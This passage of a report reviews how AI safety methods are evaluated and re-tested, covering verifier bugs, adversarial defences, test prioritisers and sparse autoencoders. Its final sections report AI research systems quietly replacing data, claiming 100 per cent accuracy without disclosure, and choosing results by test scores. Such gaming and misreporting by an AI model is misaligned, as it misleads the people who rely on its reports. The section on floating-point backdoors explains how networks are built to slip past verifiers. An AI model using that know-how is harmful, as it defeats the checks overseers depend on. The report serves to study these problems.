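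This test cannot detect the more dangerous error, which is reporting that a false property holds. Since every property in the test is true, a program that always answered "holds" would score 225 out of 225. The researchers therefore built a separate set with ε slightly larger than the exact distance, which made the properties false. With it they found a bug that produced false proofs in a popular verifier, which they do not name. Suppose an image of a cat must not receive the label "dog", "fox" or "wolf". The verifier has to rule out all three, but under certain settings the faulty code kept only the result of the last check. If a counterexample existed for "dog" but not for "wolf", the verifier could report that the property held. The developers have fixed the bug.

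Some of the known answers are less certain than the paper's title suggests. For 22 instances, the researchers searched numerically for counterexamples from 50 random starting points and found none, which does not prove that none exist. The exact distances also come from optimisation software that rounds numbers, so when ε is within a tiny fraction of the limit, the supposed right answer depends on that software's accuracy.

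### Networks that behave differently once deployed

All these tests check whether a verifier is right about the network its developers had in mind. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is the wrong thing to test. Verifiers normally treat a network as a mathematical function computed with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits.

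In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting before adding the 1 gives the right answer even in 32 bits. Hardware and software can change this order, sometimes from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues used these differences to build a backdoor. They added a neuron to a digit classifier that detects the precision or order of the calculation and changes the network's labels accordingly. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, failed on nearly every image when it processed them one at a time but worked normally when it processed ten together.

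The team then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on four kinds of backdoored network. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. Six missed the intermediate one, and none missed the easiest. The failure on the hardest network is more theoretical, because its backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the team tried.

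These networks are malicious by design, so the results do not show how often ordinary networks change their answers after deployment. Whether the verifiers made a mistake is also debatable, because a proof about exact arithmetic can be correct and still not cover the deployed program. The experiment does show that a user who treats such a proof as a guarantee about the running system can be badly wrong, especially if the network comes from an untrustworthy source.

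Szász and colleagues prove that a standard way of computing ranges is safe if the deployed system always calculates in the same way and the range computation matches its precision, rounding rules and order of operations. They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* takes a related approach, verifying the code that carries out the network's calculations, including its rounding. Such a proof is closer to the deployed system, but it still depends on the compiler and processor behaving as the verifier assumes.

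### Proofs that another program can check

The most direct remedy for unsupported "holds" answers is to make the verifier write down its proof. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the network's score was s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ at least 0.55 and x₂ at most 0.45. A verifier could supply the multipliers 2 and 3. A separate program would multiply the first limit by 2 and the second by 3, subtract to get 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 1.10 − 1.35, and add 0.5 to confirm that s is at least 0.25. This check would not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

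For a network with ReLU neurons, the proof must also list the cases the verifier split the problem into. The checker confirms that these cases cover every permitted input and that the arithmetic in each is right. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so it is easier to get right, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

A proof gets longer as the number of cases grows. If a verifier had to split on 20 neurons in every combination, the proof would need to cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. Verifiers usually settle many branches earlier, but hard instances can still produce long proofs that take time to write, store and check. Users also most need proofs for these instances, because other tools are least likely to confirm the answer.

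Proofs are still not widely used. Zhou and colleagues point out that methods for producing them are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot test most other tools. NeuralSAT's developers have published work on generating and checking proofs, but VNN-COMP does not require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. If the organisers introduced it, a tool could no longer earn points for an unsupported "holds" answer. A checked proof about exact arithmetic would still not rule out the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built.

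## What happens when outsiders re-test safety methods?

Few safety methods produce anything like a proof that a second program could check. Developers usually test their own methods and publish the results, and readers learn how good a test was only if somebody else repeats it or designs a harder one. Other researchers have re-tested defences for image classifiers, methods of testing neural networks, and a technique for interpreting language models.

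### Defences for image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A defence changes the classifier or its training to prevent this. To test a defence, researchers run an attack, a program that searches for harmful changes no larger than a set limit, ε. They then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly.

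An attack can only set an upper limit on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 images correctly and its developers' attack fools it on 30 of them, so they report robust accuracy of 60 per cent. If an outsider's attack fools it on another 35 of the 90, the true figure is at most 25 per cent. A weak attack therefore inflates the score, and the developers who choose the attack want a high one.

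In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from one year of a leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). These were all the defences that year whose authors argued, without a mathematical proof, that their method withstood an attacker who knew everything about the network. Six failed completely and one failed partly. The table shows some of the results.

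| Defence | Accuracy under the authors' attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Both methods that held up use adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. One was cascade adversarial training, whose authors had used a strong attack and reported a modest figure. The other was the standard version by Madry and colleagues, which kept 47 per cent accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30 per cent at the same ε. The encoding had therefore made the classifier less robust, although the weaker attack used by the encoding's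 authors had made it look much more robust.

One of the seven failures is debatable. The method was a way of detecting adversarial examples, and its developers told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence.

Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested 13 newer defences from ICLR and two similar conferences. By then nearly all authors tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, whereas almost none had done so in 2017. All 13 defences still failed, and most added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the team behind each defence. All but one team replied, and those that did accepted that the attacks worked.

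### Why the authors' own attacks were too weak

Many defences hindered the attack without making the network more robust. Most attacks use the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. In seven of the nine ICLR papers, the defence removed the gradient, randomised it or made it misleading. Attacks that relied on the gradient then failed, but a different attack could still find adversarial examples.

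Sometimes the authors' own results suggested that their tests were flawed. The developers of thermometer encoding reported 80 per cent accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but only 67 per cent against adversarial examples made on a different network. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the first attack was evidently working badly.

Other authors ruled out stronger attacks without trying them. The developers of random resizing called one "computationally impossible", and PixelDefend's developers dismissed another partly because of the computation it required. Athalye and colleagues found practical ways round both difficulties.

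By 2020 a common fault in testing a new defence was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier one without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier critics were partly responsible, because they had published their successful attacks but not the reasoning and failed attempts that led to them.

A re-test that breaks a method does not always mean the authors were careless. A critic needs only one attack that works, while the authors have to rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Athalye and colleagues developed new techniques for some of their re-tests, which the original authors could hardly have used. The 2020 study is stronger evidence of inadequate testing, since its attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the authors had tried.

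Better guidance did not solve the problem. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradients, and warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still came to treat the absence of these signs as enough evidence that a defence was sound.

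### Standard test suites

A fixed set of attacks leaves developers less room to choose weak ones. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 classifiers from recent papers, not counting those whose output varies at random. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points and had originally been tested with an attack that needed much more computation.

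The drops were very uneven. Among the 46 classifiers for which Croce and Hein's main table gives both old and new figures, the median drop was 3.9 points and the mean was 9.8. Eleven classifiers accounted for about three-quarters of the total drop. Most authors had therefore overstated their results modestly, but a minority of the defences largely failed.

Even so, the ranking changed a great deal. The largest group consists of 25 classifiers of small colour photographs, tested at the same ε. The classifier with the highest reported accuracy, 68.7 per cent, scored 36.5 per cent in the re-test and came 17th. Sixteen of the 25 had better reported results than Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, but only nine of these still did better in the re-test.

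Croce and Hein had an interest in making their suite look powerful, but adversarial examples are as easy to check as a verifier's counterexamples. Their sample is a greater concern because several authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code. If those authors' defences were weaker than average, the true drops are larger than reported.

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 96.38 per cent for their digit classifier. AutoAttack showed that the classifier was robust on at most 93.96 per cent of the test images, and a formal method proved that it was robust on at least 93.32 per cent. The classifier was therefore almost as robust as reported, but the published figure was too high by at least 2.4 percentage points.

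*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to test classifiers independently of their developers, with more than 120 evaluations. It excludes three kinds of defence that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as those that behave randomly. The best entries were still variants of adversarial training.

A fixed suite can also be too weak for a particular defence. One classifier's developers had reported 52.4 per cent accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 per cent, and a simple attack adapted to the classifier reduced it to 7.4 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can fully automate the testing of defences. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's position, because they present AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench also accepts results from adapted attacks.

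### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), but it lists only defended classifiers, so readers cannot see how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* adds undefended classifiers as a baseline. The newest defended classifiers come closer to that baseline than early ones did, but they still make substantially more errors on unaltered images, especially in harder datasets.

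Researchers who don't use such benchmarks can still run weak tests in many ways. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) say that many evaluations use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. They built a benchmark that ranks attack programs so researchers can choose a strong one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes robustness results as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation.

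The defences that have survived re-testing have serious limitations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training works poorly for large models and does not protect against kinds of change the developers left out of training. Randomised smoothing, which gives a provable guarantee by adding random noise to the input, usually covers only changes too small for a person to notice and needs a lot of computation. *Position* (2025) calls progress slow even on the simple problem of small changes to images, and blames this partly on evaluations that lack rigour.

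Re-testing takes time and expertise. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do it in *AutoAdvExBench*. Their agent broke 75 per cent of defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of defences in real research code. With a stronger language model, it broke 54 per cent of the exercise defences and 21 per cent of the real ones. AI agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

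### Neuron coverage and the choice of test inputs

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Its developers compared the two measures on ten random test inputs and concluded that neuron coverage was much better at showing how thorough a test was.

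Code coverage is a weak baseline for testing neural networks, because a typical network runs the same code for every image, so a single image can cover nearly all of it. Neuron coverage does vary. All 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together activated between 57.7 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. But this does not show that tests with higher coverage find more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) later reported only a weak connection between coverage and how robust a network is.

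Weiss and Tonella tested neuron coverage more directly in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022). They studied test prioritisers, which sort unlabelled inputs so that people can first check the ones a network has probably misclassified. Feng and colleagues had introduced a prioritiser called DeepGini in 2020 and reported that it outperformed both neuron coverage and surprise coverage, which measures how unusual a network's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data.

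DeepGini uses the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that a network assigns to the possible labels:

DeepGini score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

An input with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. One with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.185, so people check the first input before the second. A simpler measure subtracts only the highest probability from 1. It gives 0.4 and 0.1, which puts the inputs in the same order.

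Weiss and Tonella wrote their own code without looking at the original, trained 100 networks for each task and compared 39 prioritisers. They also replaced the adversarial examples that Feng and colleagues had used as difficult inputs with blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. The adversarial examples had favoured DeepGini because an attack typically makes the smallest change that flips the label. The wrong label then scores only slightly higher than the right one, and DeepGini prioritises inputs with such close scores.

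The table gives the average percentage of faults detected, a score that is higher when misclassified inputs come earlier in the order. A random order scores about 50.

| Method | Digits | Digits, with corrupted images added | Photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 1 minus the highest probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| Best surprise method | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
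| Neuron coverage (eight variants) | 38.6–56.9 | 29.8–70.4 | 48.6–50.4 | 26.5–60.1 |

DeepGini still outperformed the methods it was compared with in the paper that introduced it, even on data that did not favour it. But its score on difficult digits fell by more than 10 points, from above 98 in the original study. Neuron coverage was often no better than a random order and sometimes much worse.

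However, DeepGini did no better than the simpler measure. This was inevitable for the film reviews, because each review is either positive or negative. If the higher probability is p, the DeepGini score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so both methods always put the reviews in the same order. With ten possible labels the orders can differ, but the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.3 points on any test set. Feng and colleagues had considered entropy, another standard measure of uncertainty, but did not test it because they thought DeepGini was simpler and better justified.

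A random baseline was equally informative when the researchers used the prioritisers to choose data for retraining. On the digits with corrupted images, retraining on inputs chosen by one coverage method raised accuracy from 93.7 to 94.7 per cent, but retraining on randomly chosen inputs raised it to 95.5 per cent.

Weiss and Tonella had some stake in the result because they had developed a software library for measuring uncertainty. They also ran one kind of neuron coverage with two sections per neuron, instead of the 1,000 or 10,000 in the original study, because the larger versions took too long. This may have put that method at an unfair disadvantage, but the other coverage methods also did poorly.

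### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's internal activity into features. If one feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, researchers can watch it to detect when the model is processing that concept, or strengthen it to steer the model towards writing about the bridge.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting concepts in a language model and steering its answers towards them. The tests used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0.

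| Method | Steering (maximum 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words (prompting) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

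Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. It beat the sparse autoencoder on both tasks.

The last two rows show that much of the failure at detection came from the labels, the descriptions an automatic system had written for each feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these were often shallow. When they used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. A program that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so this task did not require much insight into the model.

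Wu and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because they were also introducing ReFT-r1. But they reported that prompting was far better at steering than their own method, and they released the data, so others could challenge the result.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled sparse autoencoder features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They filtered out rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag for each site. On several sites, sparse autoencoders with these features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but overall they still did less well than prompting.

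The full title of their paper states that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Sparse autoencoders do outperform some of AxBench's baselines, such as difference in means, but not prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train language models to follow instructions. The objection matters for judging whether sparse autoencoders reveal something about a model, but a user who only wants to control the output has no reason to exclude the best method.

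The match with LoRA is also weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of testing LoRA on their own concepts. They did test prompting on those concepts, and its score rose, possibly because the simple tags were easier for the model to understand. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. They had also kept only the most promising features, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from a general list.

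Some parts of the reply are more convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on seven of the 11 websites and one layer of the model, then also tested it on the other four websites and another layer. They repeated the AxBench test with 100 random features and their original labels, and got results largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. The original finding held up for automatically labelled features, but it underestimated what carefully chosen features can do.

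### How critics choose what to re-test

Critics who read a paper before deciding whether to re-test it can pick the methods that look weakest. Suppose 30 of 100 defences are flawed, and critics re-test 20, of which 15 are flawed. They will report a 75 per cent failure rate, although only 30 per cent of all the defences, and 19 per cent of the 80 they did not re-test, are flawed. Critics also have less reason to publish when a re-test finds nothing wrong.

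Athalye and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking every eligible paper from one conference. The seven failures they found among nine papers are still weak evidence about other years or conferences. If the nine were a random sample of similar papers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 40 to 97 per cent.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and included only one of any two they expected to fail for the same reason. They fixed the list before they knew the results and reported all 13, so they did not leave out any defence that worked. But the defences were not a random sample, and the failure of all 13 does not mean that every defence fails.

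Croce and Hein's sample is broader, though some papers supplied several classifiers. The number of failures depends on the definition, since 48 of the 49 classifiers did worse than reported but only 13 lost more than 10 points. RobustBench's rules have the opposite effect to a critic choosing methods that seem suspect, because they exclude designs that often look robust only because they are hard to attack.

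Outsiders have probably never thoroughly tested most defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) refers to more than 50 published defences that outsiders had bypassed, while Croce and colleagues cited a count of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by 2021. Dividing the first number by the second would not give a failure rate, partly because many of those papers do not propose a defence.

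The studies of test prioritisers and sparse autoencoders cannot show how often published results in their fields hold up when re-tested, because each team concentrated on a prominent method. Prominent methods attract critics because many people use them. Wide use also makes a re-test more useful, but readers can learn little from it about methods that nobody has tried to replicate.

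## Why does the bias arise when most researchers are honest?

Developers who test a verifier have to settle many questions with no single right answer, such as whether five minutes is a fairer time limit than ten, or whether a crash should count as a failure. When two answers are defensible, they can sincerely prefer the one that helps their own tool. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* that most over-optimistic evaluations arise this way, with honest researchers interpreting ambiguity in their own favour and convincing themselves that the convenient choice is right.

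This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the results table would be the same whether researchers made their choices sincerely or cynically. Some more specific causes are easier to check against evidence.

### The expectation of a win

Nießl and colleagues say that journals and reviewers expect a paper introducing a method to show that the method beats existing ones. Ryan Burnell, who led a 2023 policy paper on AI evaluation, makes a similar complaint in the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*. He says that AI researchers focus on beating the best published result in order to get published, win contests and top leaderboards, and that this discourages them from examining their systems carefully.

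Boulesteix and colleagues add that most journal editors often exclude pure comparisons, which they find less exciting than new methods. Researchers who have spent a long time on an idea that turns out to be no better than existing ones therefore have little to publish. This must happen often, since Boulesteix and colleagues think most researchers, themselves included, have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work.

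These are the opinions of experienced researchers, none of whom measured the pressure. They are consistent with the survey, in which every paper that introduced a method reported it among the winners, but the same pattern would appear whether teams dropped disappointing methods or kept adjusting the comparison until their method won.

### Faults in one's own tool and in a rival's

A second suggested cause is that developers look for a fault when their own tool does badly but accept a bad result from a rival. Suppose two verifiers would each solve 70 of 100 instances if installed correctly, and each has an even chance of an installation fault that makes it solve ten fewer. Developers who repair only their own tool will report 70 for it and, on average, 65 for the rival. They have honestly reported the results they observed.

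Many of the failures in König and colleagues' comparison of verifiers were software errors, which a rival team could easily have mistaken for weaknesses of the algorithm. The comparison shows that such faults are common, but it doesn't show that developers usually leave them unrepaired in rivals' tools.

Nießl and colleagues found one error that worked against the developers who made it. They reran the published code for SFMEB, a method for finding genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The code scores methods from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because of a default option in the scoring software, some scores came out as 1 minus the correct value, so a rival whose correct score was 0.3 would have received 0.7. The error affected only rivals' scores, and SFMEB's true lead was larger than its developers had reported.

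This is still consistent with developers checking results selectively. SFMEB was already outperforming its rivals, so its developers had little reason to look for errors. If people stop checking once their method is ahead, some of the mistakes they miss will favour their rivals.

### Swapping the tests of two papers

Nießl and colleagues designed an experiment to find out why methods do worse in later studies than in the papers that introduced them. They took two papers that introduced methods for the same task and tested each method with the other paper's data sets, competing methods and evaluation criteria. The team had less freedom to favour either method because other researchers had already designed both tests. Unlike in the simulations of imaginary researchers described earlier, all the choices in this experiment came from real papers.

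They did this for two tasks. The first was to use molecular data to divide cancer patients into groups that differ in survival or other clinical features. The second was to find genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. Eligible papers needed public code in the programming language R that would reproduce their results. Most papers did not meet this requirement, and the team stopped searching when it had two eligible papers for each task.

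| Method | Task | Result in its own paper's test | Result in the other paper's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer groups | Clearly first, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 data sets | Among the three worst by number of data sets with significant survival differences |
| NEMO | Cancer groups | First or joint first on two of four criteria, and strong on the others | First, with significant survival differences in 16 of 34 data sets |
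| SFMEB | Gene activity | First in 13 of 15 simulated settings | Behind every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good, with some complete failures | Behind every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

All the methods except NEMO did worse in the other paper's test. Even SFMEB, which came last in some settings, clearly beat its rivals in five of the other seven.

The team also swapped the data sets, rivals and criteria one at a time, which gave 2³ = 8 combinations for the cancer methods. PINSPlus came first on the survival criteria in every combination that used its own paper's data. With NEMO's data, it was among the worst on survival. For the gene methods, the data also mattered most, and changing the rivals made little difference.

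The effect of the data surprised the researchers, because both cancer papers had used the same public archive. All ten cancer types in NEMO's test were also among the 34 in PINSPlus's. PINSPlus found significant survival differences in nine of these ten when it was run on its own paper's version of the data. The two teams had prepared the data differently, so their tests were quite different even where the papers named the same data sets. For breast cancer, PINSPlus's developers kept 363,763 methylation measurements per patient and NEMO's kept 5,000. For one type of lung cancer, PINSPlus's version had 110 patients and NEMO's had 341.

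### Skill and purpose as explanations

Bias could explain these results if PINSPlus's developers prepared the data in whatever way suited their method. Nießl and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they do not assume it, and they give two explanations that are more innocent.

One reason is that developers know their own method best. Nießl and colleagues had to choose settings for all four methods on unfamiliar data. They chose them before seeing any results and mostly kept the values from the original papers. PINSPlus's developers might have rescaled NEMO's data first, and SFMEB's developers might have picked other settings for the new simulations. Part of the drop in performance may therefore be due to the re-testers' inexperience with the methods.

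The other explanation is that the second test may not match the method's purpose. SFMEB's main advantage is that it does not need normalisation, a correction that makes samples comparable and can mislead the analysis if it goes wrong. Its developers tested it in settings where normalisation is error-prone. The settings taken from MBCdeg's paper barely tested this advantage. Conversely, most of the settings in SFMEB's paper included genes that are completely inactive in one group, and it is unclear whether MBCdeg is meant for such data.

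A method can perform worse when other researchers test it, even if its developers made every choice fairly. A specialist tool should do better on the tasks it was designed for, and a skilled user should get more out of it than a beginner. A worse result from other researchers is therefore not enough on its own to show that a team favoured its own method.

The published result may still overstate how well the method works for users without the developers' skill. Nießl and colleagues think it may be more important to know how a method performs for non-experts than for experts. The argument about purpose also applies only to developers who stated the purpose, and the four papers often left the limits of that purpose unclear.

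Unequal skill need not hurt the rivals either. Both cancer papers used a method called SNF as a rival, but one let it form at most five groups of patients and the other up to 15, and other settings differed too. SNF's results differed considerably between the two versions, but neither was consistently better. The different handling of SNF made the comparison less reliable without clearly favouring anyone.

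### Developing a method on the problems it will be tested on

Developers can overfit a method if they improve it on the same problems they later use to report its performance. Nießl and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when improvement turns into overfitting, and that readers usually cannot detect it. None of the four papers stated whether the developers had kept any test problems separate while they worked on the method.

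The experiment gives mixed evidence about this cause. NEMO was the only method whose results held up. Its developers had added its results to a comparison of existing methods they had published a year earlier, so they could not easily choose a new test to suit it. However, they already knew the test and could have tuned NEMO to it. MBCdeg relies mainly on an algorithm that other researchers had written for a different task. Its developers could not have fitted that part of the method to their own test, yet MBCdeg still did worse in the other test.

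Luck and selective publication could also have produced the overall result. Suppose four methods are no better than their rivals, and each was published only because it came first in its own test. In a new test against three equally good rivals, each has a one-in-four chance of coming first again, so on average one of the four would. That is close to what happened, although the real tests had between three and seven rivals. With only four methods, the experiment can show that these causes are possible but not how much each contributes.

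VNN-COMP allows a similar comparison for verifiers, and unequal skill matters less there because each team sets up its own tool for benchmarks that its rivals proposed. In 2026, teams had no clear advantage on the benchmarks they had proposed themselves. This is consistent with the idea that much of the drop in other fields occurs because outsiders use the methods poorly. But the teams also study one another's benchmarks in advance, which reduces the advantage of working on familiar problems, so we cannot separate the two causes from these results.

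### Incentives among people who build safety benchmarks

Developers who don't create their own benchmarks can choose only from those that other people build and maintain. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks for generative AI covering subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university.

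Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, although the group knew that benchmarks go out of date. They blamed the cost and the lack of reward. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anybody was using it. Another said he would need new data, which were hard to get in his field.

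The participant who did update his benchmark gave each data set an estimated expiry date, because he expected AI companies to add published questions to their training data, after which models would no longer fail on them. He also thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks for public relations. Participants in industry said they relied on internal tests for real decisions, using methods such as deliberate attacks and records of how people use the product.

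These accounts suggest that researchers get credit for publishing a benchmark but little for keeping it useful. If that is common, developers of safety methods will often work with old, familiar problems, which are easier to tune their methods to. That conclusion is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not ask whether people choose or build benchmarks to favour their own methods.

The sample is also very small, with only five interviews. Li and colleagues found participants through their professional networks and social media, and they warn that interviewees may want to appear competent. So few interviews can reveal a motive that surveys of papers would miss, but they cannot show how common it is.

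### Two AI research systems with controlled choices

AI research systems, sometimes called AI scientists, use language models to plan experiments, write and run the code, and report the results. They have no careers to advance, so if their papers show the same bias, ambition cannot be the only cause.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a program must sort sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The task was new, so the language models could not have learned the answers or the usual benchmarks from the internet.

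For the first test, Luo and colleagues prepared 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and shuffled them for every run. The systems had to choose four. Each benchmark came with an invented previous best score, which was higher for easier benchmarks.

Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty. In 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, it chose the first four benchmarks on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy benchmarks 47.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the previous scores, that share fell to 18.0 per cent, and its choices were spread about evenly over the five levels of difficulty.

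Neither system favoured benchmarks on which its own method did well. But this test could hardly have detected such a preference, because the systems chose their benchmarks before running any experiments. Easy benchmarks do not necessarily help a method beat its rivals, since a previous best score of 95 per cent limits the lead to five points. They can still make a paper look impressive, because it can report high accuracy to readers who may not know how easy the problems were.

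In the second test, Luo and colleagues gave 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples the wrong label, so a program that had not seen the labels should score at most about 80 or 70 per cent. They found no sign that either system had used the test labels during training. However, in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of these it reported 100 per cent accuracy. Its papers did not always disclose the change of data. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs, and its papers disclosed neither case.

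These substitutions did not always improve the score. In one of Agent Laboratory's two cases, the result was 66 per cent, below the expected limit of 70. The reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. A human researcher in a hurry might take the same shortcut and forget to mention it.

Next, the researchers offered the systems two equally reasonable metrics. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours. By changing some of the test labels, the researchers could make either metric give the worse result. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse result. When the colour metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used others, including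 some it had devised itself. Luo and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and found no evidence that the systems chose metrics to make their results look better.

The final test did reveal a bias towards good results. Researchers normally use training data to build a program, validation data to choose between versions, and test data only once, to measure the chosen version. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on all three kinds of data, and recorded which one it selected. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. If the systems had ignored the test scores, their selections would have stayed about the same.

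| System | Experiment selected | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

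With reversed scores, The AI Scientist v2 selected the experiment with the worst training and validation results almost half the time. Both systems include a step that evaluates finished experiments and has access to the test scores. Like the team that tries 20 settings and reports the highest score, a system that runs many experiments and keeps the one with the best test score will report results that are partly luck, even if nobody wants a particular method to win.

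The two systems date from 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a model far weaker than current ones. A better model might substitute data less often, but it would not by itself solve the selection problem as long as the step that picks the final result has access to the test scores.

### Later evidence from AI research agents

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that could run experiments or other research tasks. Developers had published the code for 20 of them, but had published the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only nine. They disclosed how they selected results for 16 systems. For the other eight, readers cannot tell how many attempts preceded the published one. The count of 16 is approximate, because a second person who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed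 with the first on this question only 60 per cent of the time.

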